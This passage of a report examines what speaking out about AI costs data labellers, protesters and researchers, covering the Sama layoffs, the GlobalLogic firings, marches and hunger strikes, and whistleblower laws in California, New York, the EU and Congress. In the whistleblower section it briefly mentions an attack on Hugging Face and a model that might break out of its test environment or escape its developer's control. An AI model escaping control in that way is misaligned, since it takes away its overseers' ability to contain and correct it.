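Grace says she and her colleagues heard that Meta ended the work because of the newspaper reports. The Slop News, a little-known site, quotes Meta as saying that it ended the work because Sama did not meet its standards. According to Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* (2026), Sama said that changes in clients' programmes were common in the industry and that it had tried to save the jobs in talks with Meta. Grace's and Meta's explanations could both be true, since Meta may have objected to Sama's standards because Sama's workers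 had talked to the press.

The layoffs show a risk that the formula in the first section leaves out. When a contractor depends on one client and a worker exposes that client, all her colleagues may lose their jobs. At Grace's wage, the 1,108 workers would together have earned about $255,000 a month, less than the hypothetical researcher earns in a year. Cancelling that much work makes little difference to an AI company's finances, but the workers may blame whoever spoke out.

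### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, which is owned by the Japanese company Hitachi, employed about 1,800 people in the United States in January 2025 to rate and rewrite the answers of Google's AI. That month Ricardo Levario and other members of the Alphabet Workers Union used the company's online social channels to send colleagues a survey on pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. A manager told staff that they could still chat about films, food and pets, but that money and days off were not really "work-appropriate" subjects.

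American labour law generally lets employees discuss their pay at work if they may discuss other private matters there. Levario, a rater at GlobalLogic, sent a whistleblower complaint to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8.59 a.m. on Monday, and Levario had lost his job by 1 p.m. Another rater, Michael Bailey, recorded a disciplinary meeting in which a manager warned him about trying to "rally the troops". GlobalLogic fired him after finding the recording in a private union chat. It also fired a third worker, who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties might affect their right to join the union.

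GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, so its reasons are unknown. The timing and the recording still make retaliation more plausible here than in most of the disputes at OpenAI. Union membership tripled after Levario's dismissal, but the original number of members is unknown.

In August 2025 more than 200 people working on Google's AI lost their jobs in at least two rounds of layoffs, and some suspected retaliation. Earlier layoffs weaken the case for retaliation, because the contractor GlobalLogic had already let go hundreds of raters in the first months of the year and Google may have needed fewer of them. Google said the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and those companies were responsible for their working conditions.

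Levario and Bailey complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise. President Trump had removed a board member in January 2025, which left too few to decide cases. The board was issuing decisions again by April 2026, but the outcome of the two men's complaints is unclear.

### Why they organise anyway

Low-paid workers have less to lose than researchers, so the chance of a modest raise can justify the risk of speaking out if they can get by in the months that follow. Many of the people in these cases had already lost their jobs. The Kenyan moderators sued jointly after the layoffs, when Sama could no longer threaten to dismiss them. They could still fear being blacklisted, and the migrants among them could fear having to leave Kenya.

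Labellers also have more grievances in common than researchers do. Two researchers at the same company may have very different share grants and views on the danger of AI. Moderators at Sama watched the same kind of videos for similar pay, so a demand for better wages and counselling suited nearly all of them. They could also expect to benefit personally if they won, whereas the benefit of a researcher's public warning about AI is spread across everyone on Earth.

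Outside help makes it easier for workers to speak out. Foxglove and the Kenyan law firm Nzili and Sumbi have supported the moderators for years, and American raters turned to an established union. But lawyers do not cover workers' living expenses, so this support helps most after a worker has found another income.

One group's protest can also encourage another's. The Data Labelers Association grew out of Kinyua's sense that the court cases had drawn attention to moderators but not to labellers, according to The African Innovators Series' *Joan Kinyua on the Architecture of Invisibility in the AI Economy* (2026). The association campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. The association and the Africa Content Moderators Union were still active in June 2026, when they joined other groups in calling for an international convention on platform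 work, according to The Standard's *Kenyan platform workers demand protection against exploitation* (2026).

### What labellers can and cannot see

Labellers see raw material that researchers often see only as a finished dataset. Workers in Nairobi watched bathroom footage from Meta's glasses on ordinary shifts, while an engineer could work on the glasses for years without seeing any. Michael Geoffrey Asia, the association's secretary general, knew that people wrote the messages for some AI sex chatbots because he was paid to write them.

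Raters also know how carefully the training data was made. In the American survey, 87 per cent said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time per task thought it was often too short to do the work accurately. If hurried raters approve wrong or dangerous answers, a model may learn to give similar ones, and its developers may not realise why it does so.

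But labellers work on small, separate tasks. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reports that Google's raters told the *Guardian* they worked in silos. Labellers are unlikely to see the results of internal safety tests, the logs of an incident like the Hugging Face attack, or the argument over whether to release a model. In the American survey, 74 per cent of respondents worried that AI would spread disinformation. That is a reasonable opinion, but unlike their accounts of rushed ratings, it is not inside evidence.

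Labellers can partly overcome this by telling each other what they see. If thirty workers learn that they all see abusive requests every week, they know such requests aren't rare, which one worker couldn't tell from seeing a single request. GlobalLogic's limits on conversation may therefore have kept workers from recognising safety problems, as well as discouraging union talk.

### Whose employee, and in which country?

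Direct employees know which company to sue. Google employed Liguori and Kirsch directly, so it could not respond that they worked for somebody else, which is what it says about GlobalLogic's raters. Self-employed labellers are in an even weaker position because most employment rights do not cover them.

On 8 April 2026, the US National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google and the contractor Accenture Flex were joint employers of a group of writers and design analysts, and that both had to bargain with their union. Google denies employing them and said it would appeal, according to Smith (2026) in *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling*. If the ruling stands, GlobalLogic's raters could cite it, but they would still have to prove that Google also controls their work.

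Workers can lose their jobs even after their union wins recognition. In 2023 a team of 58 YouTube Music contractors voted unanimously to unionise. Fortune (2024) reports that two of them were asking Austin's city council for support the following year when a colleague told them they had all just been laid off. The timing does not prove that the union was the reason, though clients seldom have to explain why they end a contract.

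Suing is harder when the company is based abroad. Motaung's lawyers first had to show that a Kenyan court could hear a claim against companies incorporated in the United States and Ireland. They succeeded partly because Meta sells advertising in Kenya. In the lawsuit over Ethiopia, the High Court relied on the review centre that Facebook had in Nairobi when the claimants filed their petition (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). An AI company might be much harder to sue in a country where it has labelling done but has no office and few customers. If the moderators win and Meta refuses to pay, they may also have to ask an American or Irish court to enforce the judgment.

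Governments that want outsourcing jobs have a reason not to press the companies. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side. The groups that campaigned for an international convention asked for the right to settle disputes in the country where the work is done. According to HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* (2026), they objected to terms that require Kenyan workers to go to places such as the Netherlands to pursue a complaint. The plane ticket alone could cost someone on Grace's wage several months' pay.

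## Street protests against AI development

Anyone can join a street protest against AI development, including people who have never worked in AI and have no secrets to reveal, but few do. The biggest American march so far, in San Francisco in July 2026, drew between 200 and 400 people. Some sympathisers can't spare the time or money, and others fear for their careers, but these pressures explain who attends better than they explain why the crowds are so small.

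### The marches of 2025 and 2026

PauseAI, an international group that began in 2023, wants a pause in frontier AI development. It does not allow civil resistance, such as blocking a company's doors. Guido Reichstadter wanted to use such methods and helped found another group, Stop AI, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026).

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, leads a third group, Stop the AI Race. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that the group wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if all the others credibly do the same. An employee can support this demand without wanting her own company to fall behind.

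In September 2026 marchers urged San Francisco's mayor to declare an AI state of emergency and called on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). In October Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists and by civil rights and union leaders, organised rallies across 50 American cities and campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that they wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules.

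The makeup of the crowds has varied between marches. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the marchers in San Francisco in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports that July's march attracted students, AI professionals and long-standing residents. In London in February, PauseAI marched with a new group, Pull the Plug. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes illustrators who feared for their work marching alongside people who feared extinction. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes three marchers, aged 24, 33 and 60, from a second London march in November.

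Most marchers ran little risk of arrest. In July the police closed streets for them, according to *San Francisco*, a report on the partisan German site rf-news. The report adds that earlier protests at OpenAI's headquarters had led to arrests and criminal charges. Police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking Anthropic's front doors on the day its shares began trading. A police lieutenant said they would get a ticket and a court date and then be released, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). In August about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, and the protest ended in arrests, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

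| Protest | Press estimate | Organisers' count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | A few dozen | – | Transformer |
| London, February 2026 (weekend) | About 300 at its peak | 500 over the whole day | Transformer |
| San Francisco, March 2026 (Saturday) | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | Nearly 200 | Transformer, Financial Express |
| San Francisco, 11 July 2026 (Saturday) | Over 200, about 350 or about 400 | – | Hindustan Times, rf-news, Financial Express |
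| San Francisco, 17 September 2026 (Thursday) | Dozens | – | Africanews |
| San Francisco, 20 October 2026 (Tuesday) | About two dozen | – | KQED |
| San Francisco, 19 November 2026 (Thursday) | More than 100 | – | Pho |
| London, November 2026 (weekend) | Hundreds | – | Yeni Şafak |

The crowd estimates for July differ by a factor of two, so small differences in size between marches are unreliable. But the four largest marches were all on weekends. The September rally began on a Thursday morning, and Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the crowd at only about two dozen.

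### Hunger strikes

Hunger strikes have demanded more of participants than any other protest against AI so far. Reichstadter, a 45-year-old father of two, began one outside Anthropic's headquarters on 1 September 2025 and took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later and ended it sooner. Morgan reports that neither company responded.

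Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), he wanted the company to stop using AI to improve AI, stop training models and put at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. A second person joined him the next day. Callender said he would end the strike if his health fell below limits he had set, or if he found a better use of his time. On 2 December, his tenth day, Pho (2026) observed in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that AI safety advocates are much less open to drastic measures than their sense of urgency would suggest.

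A hunger strike needs little money, but it takes weeks of free time and can cause lasting injury. Most employees would have to use up their holiday or resign. Callender had already spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026). He said he now crosses the road in front of oncoming cars to save ten seconds, because he doesn't expect to have much time left. Fear of this kind motivates people to protest and also gives them less reason to protect their savings or careers.

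### What it costs to attend

An ordinary march is far cheaper, but it can still be expensive for someone on hourly pay. Suppose a weekday march takes three hours, plus an hour's travel each way. A GlobalLogic rater on $16 an hour would lose $80 in pay. If she also paid $125 for a babysitter and $20 for the train, the total would be $225, or about 14 hours' wages. The hypothetical researcher in the first section would keep her salary if she took the morning off, and would spend $145 on childcare and travel, which is about what she earns in an hour.

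Protos' hostile article *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week to help prepare its October walkouts. That money gives a few people time to plan, but the people they recruit still have to leave work or class on a Tuesday. Only about two dozen came to OpenAI's office.

Non-citizens also have to consider their right to stay. Applicants for American visas must disclose past arrests, even those that did not lead to a conviction, so a minor offence that a citizen could settle in a morning in court may cause a foreign researcher trouble for years. Obeying the law reduces this risk but may not remove it. In 2025 the US government revoked the visas of foreign students over pro-Palestinian activism, including some who had not been charged with a crime.

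### Could a march damage a career in AI?

*You Should Come to The AI Protest*, a post that invited AI company staff to the July march, argues that attendance is "unlikely to be used against you". It dismisses the idea that someone would lose out on a job because a background check revealed that they had marched. The post makes an exception for people with strong reason to think that a particular employer would reject them and that they could do far more good in that job than elsewhere. It also acknowledges that marchers could be photographed and get into trouble at work.

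The point about background checks is probably right, since they usually cover criminal records and past employment. But AI safety is a small field, and a hiring manager might recognise an applicant from a news photograph even without a background check. The post cites two sections of California's Labor Code that stop employers from controlling their employees' political activity, but concedes that other terms of employment might make them useless. These sections also offer little practical help to an applicant who is turned down before the interview stage and never learns why.

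Marchers' behavior gives mixed evidence about whether they fear for their careers. Aleesa Carbo, a student on a fellowship whose alumni often go on to companies such as Anthropic, let the *San Francisco Chronicle* print her name in July, so she evidently thought the risk acceptable. Two of the three people quoted at London's November march gave only their first names, though they may have been worried about online abuse rather than their careers.

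The risk of being punished for protesting depends largely on the kind of protest. Less than three weeks after the July march, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a staff letter about preparing to slow AI development, so it would be awkward for either company to punish someone for marching peacefully for a conditional pause. Occupying an office is riskier, and some Google staff lost their jobs after the 2024 sit-ins.

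Even a small career risk matters to someone with a lot to lose. Suppose a job at a frontier company would pay an applicant $1 million more over several years than her next best offer. If marching creates a 1 in 1,000 chance that she loses that job, her expected loss is $1,000. At 1 in 100, it is $10,000. A nurse or an illustrator marching beside her has no such job to lose, and neither does someone who has already turned away from the industry. Matthew Khoriaty, for example, told Marketplace he had rejected an Amazon job paying nearly $200,000 for an AI safety fellowship at a third of the pay. The career risk therefore falls mostly on the people the post is mainly meant to recruit. Their support is valuable because they can say that they build these systems and still want to slow down.

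One reader suggested wearing a mask, which protects a marcher from photographers but also hides that someone from an AI company came. The post makes a better suggestion, that employees agree to go only if colleagues go too. This works like the quorum for signatures on a staff letter.

### Who is free to protest

The sociologist Doug McAdam used the term "biographical availability" for freedom from commitments that make protest harder or riskier, such as a full-time job, a marriage or children. In a 1986 article he tested the idea on Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that brought mostly white northern students to Mississippi to register Black voters. Opponents murdered three civil rights workers at the start of the campaign. McAdam compared the application forms of 720 people who went with those of 239 who withdrew after being accepted.

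Nearly all the applicants were free of such commitments, so availability helps to explain who applied, but it explains much less about who went. Both groups believed strongly in the cause, but those who went had more experience of activism, belonged to more organisations and had closer ties to other volunteers. McAdam's findings support the advice to bring colleagues, and suggest that a researcher who is free to attend a protest will probably stay at home if none of her friends are going.

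Many reports on AI protests feature students and people in their twenties, as McAdam's idea would predict. Reichstadter, a middle-aged father, is an exception. Journalists may also prefer to interview young people, and nobody has published a proper survey of the marchers.

In *Voice and Equality* (1995), the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady measured money and free time separately. They screened about 15,000 Americans by telephone and interviewed roughly 2,500 of them at length. They recorded family income and calculated free time as the hours left after paid work, housework, childcare, study and sleep. They also counted civic skills, such as writing letters and running meetings, which people often practise at work or in church.

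Income strongly predicted who gave money to political campaigns. About 6 per cent of people with family incomes below $15,000 had donated, compared with 56 per cent of those above $75,000. The gap was far smaller for protest, at 3 per cent and 7 per cent. Free time depended mainly on whether people had a job, young children or a working spouse, and hardly at all on income.

People with more money may have less free time. A researcher at a frontier AI lab who works seventy hours a week can easily pay for a lawyer but may not have a Saturday free to protest, while a programmer who has just lost her job has plenty of free time but dwindling savings. If AI causes mass layoffs, more people will have the time and a reason to protest, but less money to do it with.

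Multiplying hours by wages can hide the difference between losing pay and losing free time. A commenter on *Why aren't we protesting AI acceleration in the street?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people on a fixed salary can't earn more by working an extra hour. A salaried researcher who marches on a Saturday therefore loses no pay, but she gives up a day of rest that she may need.

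### The Yellow Vests

The French Yellow Vest protests, which began in November 2018, show that people with little money can protest in large numbers. As many as 287,000 people came out on a single day, equivalent by population to about 1.4 million in the United States. Weinberg's *U.S. AI-labor protests could eventually resemble the French Yellow-Vest protests* cites a survey in which participants' median income was about 30 per cent below the national median and 47 per cent had never protested before. The survey's first results came from only 166 questionnaires, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

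The Yellow Vests objected to a planned rise in fuel tax, and those who drove to work could calculate what they would lose each month. For them, a low income was a reason to protest as well as an obstacle. They could also hope for quick relief, and in December President Macron promised to raise the monthly minimum wage by €100.

Taking part was convenient too. People gathered at roundabouts and tollbooths across the country, often close to home, and the big demonstrations took place at weekends. Drivers already had to keep a yellow vest in the car. The roundabouts also gave newcomers a place to meet and make friends, which matters if McAdam is right about personal ties.

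The protests were still dangerous. At least a dozen people died, and five lost a hand to police grenades. Many people with little money to spare took risks far greater than those of a Saturday march with a police escort.

The extinction that AI protesters fear would be far worse than a fuel tax, but it does not add to anyone's monthly bills. The protests also take place mainly outside company offices in San Francisco and London, where few of the people worried about AI live.

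### Why the crowds are small

A lack of spare time or money is probably a secondary reason for the low turnout. If it kept away two people for every one who marched in July, their attendance would have raised the highest estimate from 400 to 1,200, in a region of more than seven million people.

Well-paid AI staff provide a better test of whether money keeps people from marching. Seventeen days after the march, 863 employees of Anthropic and OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Even if every marcher had been one of these signatories, more than half of the signatories would have been absent. Almost all of them could presumably have afforded the train fare. Some may have lacked time or feared for their careers, and others may have become worried only after the march, when they learned of the attack on Hugging Face.

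News clearly affects how many people sign up to volunteer. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after that attack and reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reposted newspaper article. People's savings and free time did not suddenly increase that week, so they don't explain the jump. But signing up takes only a minute, and the San Francisco rally nine days after Coxon's announcement was one of the smallest of the year. Existential risk also came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, so even a week of frightening news may not bring most people to a protest.

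Many sympathisers doubt that marching works. Reichstadter's 30-day hunger strike did not make Anthropic pause, and Carbo herself thought demonstrations alone might not be enough. *You Should Come to The AI Protest* answers by citing Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. But they studied attempts to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence, so their result does not show that a march of 300 people is more useful than a phone call to a politician.

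The post also cites LaGina Gause's *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, which argues that legislators respond more to protest by people with few resources, because they sacrifice more to protest. If she is right, Congress might respond more to a hundred raters who each gave up 14 hours' wages than to a hundred salaried engineers.

Disagreement with the organisers keeps other people away. At the San Francisco picnic that Marketplace attended, Callender wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development, while another guest thought better cybersecurity would deal with much of the risk. Someone who wants a conditional pause may not want to stand beside people chanting that AI staff should quit. Broader demands can attract more people. PauseAI's London protest grew from a few dozen people to about 300 in eight months, after it joined with Pull the Plug and welcomed people worried about art, jobs and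 data centres. Londoners had no more time or money than before, but AI was also more prominent in the news, which may explain some of the growth.

PauseAI could use McAdam's method to measure how spare time and money affect who protests. It could ask the 681 people who signed up in September whether they have been to a march since, then compare those who have with those who haven't on free time, savings, friends in the movement and children.

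## Laws that protect or pay whistleblowers

An employee who takes evidence of a danger to a regulator may depend on a whistleblower law, though people who join a street march rarely need one. Most of these laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California and New York protect some warnings about dangers that break no law, and a bill in the US Congress would protect more. Even workers who win their cases usually get the money long after they needed it.

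### Dangerous but legal

American whistleblower laws each tend to cover one industry or one kind of offence, and Congress has often written them after a disaster. The accounting fraud at the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud. The 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewards people who report violations of securities law.

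*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the attack on Hugging Face to show a gap in whistleblower protection. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might break out of its test environment and had warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Private-sector laws mostly protect only reports of an offence, and it is not an offence to build a model that is good at hacking.

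Anthropic's stock market listing in November brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report fraud against shareholders. An employee would have a good claim to protection if she reported that the company had told investors a model passed safety tests it had failed. But an employee who thinks Anthropic is reckless for refusing to slow down alone has no fraud to report, because the prospectus told investors that it wouldn't.

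British law is broader here, since the disclosures that section 43J safeguards can concern a danger to health or safety that breaks no rule.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to protect AI company staff who warn of a danger. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have qualified. Contractors and their data labellers do not qualify.

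One of two things these employees may report is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a particular way, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold too high. An employee who expects a model to contribute to 200 suicides over a year might get no protection, because no single incident would kill more than 50 people.

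Employees may also report a breach of SB 53 itself, which could be more useful because they do not have to predict how many people will die. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so one that skips a test it promised in its framework may be breaking the law.

Under SB 53, a protected report can go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not protect disclosures to newspapers or outside evaluators, so it would not cover conversations like Tomek Korbak's with Ryan Greenblatt.

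Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its officers and directors. Colleagues or managers may still work out who made the report if it describes a test that only four people ran.

An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, the company would have to produce the evidence that the public has never seen. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. It can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, which might come within weeks, whereas a final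 judgment could take years.

California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry but requires a suspected breach of the law. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts this. SB 53 does not expressly give employees this advantage.

### New York's two laws and its tip line

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large AI developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which in several respects protects them better than SB 53 would.

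Section 740 covers current and former employees of any private employer, and many independent contractors. They may report a breach of the law or a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The section sets no minimum number of deaths, and workers do not need to have had a safety job. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but must normally try to tell their employer before going to a public body.

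A worker punished for such a report has two years to sue. The court can order her employer to give her the job back, pay her lost wages and "other remuneration", and cover her legal fees. It can add punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously. The court has no deadline for deciding the case.

In September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential online portal. The legal news site Mondaq lists the laws she could use, including a state law on data security, the federal law against hacking and RAISE. She can act under these laws only if someone has violated them. James can therefore receive a tip about a danger that breaks no law, but she may only be able to warn other officials about it.

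The portal keeps a worker's identity confidential but pays her nothing, and her protection from dismissal still comes from laws such as section 740. The appeal may nevertheless make companies more careful. The Mondaq article advising AI companies says that punishing someone who has complained, or may be about to, carries "significant legal risk".

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many more people than either state law. It protects employees, self-employed workers, contractors' staff, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for helping a whistleblower. Since 2 August 2026, these protections have also covered people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act.

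The Directive requires a suspected breach of EU law, but this leaves a smaller gap than most American laws do, because the AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks to the public. A release that is legal in the United States may therefore be illegal in Europe, and a worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it is.

A worker can report a breach inside the company or go straight to the authorities, including the EU's AI Office, which opened a channel for AI whistleblowers in November 2025. An authority has three months to tell her what it has done, or six in justified cases. She can go to the press and keep her protection if nobody takes appropriate action in time, or immediately if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger.

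Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, an employer that punishes a whistleblower must prove that it had another reason. The whistleblower is entitled to full compensation and to temporary help while the case continues, but each country's law determines how much she gets and how fast. A researcher in Paris could use these rights against an American company's French subsidiary. A colleague in San Francisco can send the same report to the EU's AI Office, but she would probably have to fight a dismissal under American law.

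### The federal bill

In May 2025 US Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone who pays one of these people for work. A GlobalLogic rater could therefore sue GlobalLogic for dismissing her, but probably could not sue Google for cancelling the contract that paid for her job. An evaluator at METR would have the same difficulty with OpenAI.

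The bill protects reports of two kinds of problem. The first is a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, which would probably include the kind of weakness Leopold Aschenbrenner says he described in his memo at OpenAI. The second, called an "AI violation", is either a breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The part about failing to respond to dangers would protect some warnings about legal conduct. Workers need only reasonably believe that the problem exists.

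She could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General or a member of Congress. She could also tell her manager or a colleague with the power to act. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press.

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, she could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away, and an employer could not force her into private arbitration first.

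The federal AI whistleblower bill would let workers go to court only after complaining to the Department of Labor. It borrows the department's procedure from a law that protects airline workers, which normally gives them 90 days to complain. A researcher who spends four months looking for another job before complaining might already have lost her claim. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says workers would have six years to bring a claim, which is misleading because that limit applies only to the court case.

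Under the airline procedure, if the department finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint, it can also order the employer to take the worker back before the case ends. An objection from the employer does not suspend that order. The department is supposed to investigate within 60 days, but investigations often take much longer.

### The vote that failed

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote if nobody objects. The attempt failed, and it is unclear who objected. The Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

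One senator's objection is enough to block a bill brought up through this shortcut. Earlier that month John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, used it for a bill that would make AI developers install an emergency "kill switch". Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, saying Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad rule. Paul's objection does not show what blocked Grassley's bill, because Kennedy's would have placed a new duty on developers, whereas Grassley's would mainly stop them punishing whistleblowers.

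A successful vote would not have made the bill law that month, because the House had gone home until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). Twenty-two groups outside Congress, including the National Whistleblower Center, also support the bill and wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

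If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Three of the bill's six original sponsors are Democrats. In June Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still arguing at the end of November over what to attach to the defence bill, and it is unclear whether the amendment will survive.

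### What the bill's supporters would change

The most detailed criticism of the bill comes from people who want it to pass. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen changes. Three of its four authors also wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so the agreement between the two is not independent support. One of them, Karl Koch, runs AIWI.

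Their most important change concerns equity. The bill would award twice the lost "back pay" but does not mention shares, and American courts have disagreed about whether back pay includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Doubling only the cash half would roughly replace the engineer's total lost pay, with nothing extra for the trouble of suing. For someone with a large grant that has risen in value, it would cover much less of the loss. Adding a sentence to the bill that names equity would solve this problem.

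They also want to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that it would require a whistleblower to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and would let the company defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They overstate the problem a little, because the bill protects a worwho reasonably believes that the response was inadequate, even if she is wrong. But courts would still need years to define an "appropriate" response, and until then employees would have to decide whether to report a danger without knowing how courts will interpret the phrase.

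Other proposals address non-financial pressures. One would let a worker whose visa depends on the company stay in the country and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. Another would ban contracts that discourage reporting, following an SEC rule under which such a contract is a violation even if it has stopped nobody from reporting. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in its 2024 fiscal year, and one led to an $18 million penalty.

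Gitau and colleagues would also protect outside evaluators. The history of Sarbanes-Oxley supports this proposal. According to a complaint by Grassley and another senator, the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under that law, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later widened the law's definition of a covered company. METR's staff could fall into a similar gap, since they see OpenAI's systems from inside but work for another organization.

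The proposal to protect public disclosure is harder to judge. It would cover workers who have already reported the danger without result, who reasonably believe it is imminent and serious, or who reasonably believe that an official report would be futile or lead to retaliation. After OpenAI's dismissals, many AI researchers could honestly claim to meet the third condition, so it might let them skip official channels almost whenever they liked. Companies would probably respond by telling fewer employees about sensitive projects, as Joshua Achiam warned in the debate over the "Right to Warn" letter. Requiring specific evidence for the third condition, such as a manager's threat, would reduce that risk.

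### Could Congress remove the state protections?

Some federal proposals would pre-empt state AI laws, meaning states could no longer enforce them. The Great American AI Act, a draft published in June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office says the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

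SB 53's staff protections could disappear with the rest of the law if Congress overrides it. Their place in California's Labor Code might help them survive, but they apply only to frontier AI developers and depend on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. New York's section 740 looks safer because it applies to employers in every industry. The federal draft has its own whistleblower protections, so Congress might replace California's rather than abolish them. But Obernolte and Trahan have since split the draft into 11 bills, and Congress could pass the one that overrides state law without the one that protects staff.

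The danger has probably fallen since the elections. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan is rewriting the part of the package that regulates the most powerful models so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to this change by the end of November.

President Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" ones (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order cannot repeal SB 53 by itself. The government would have to persuade a court to strike the law down or use federal funding to persuade California to change it.

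### Paying people to report

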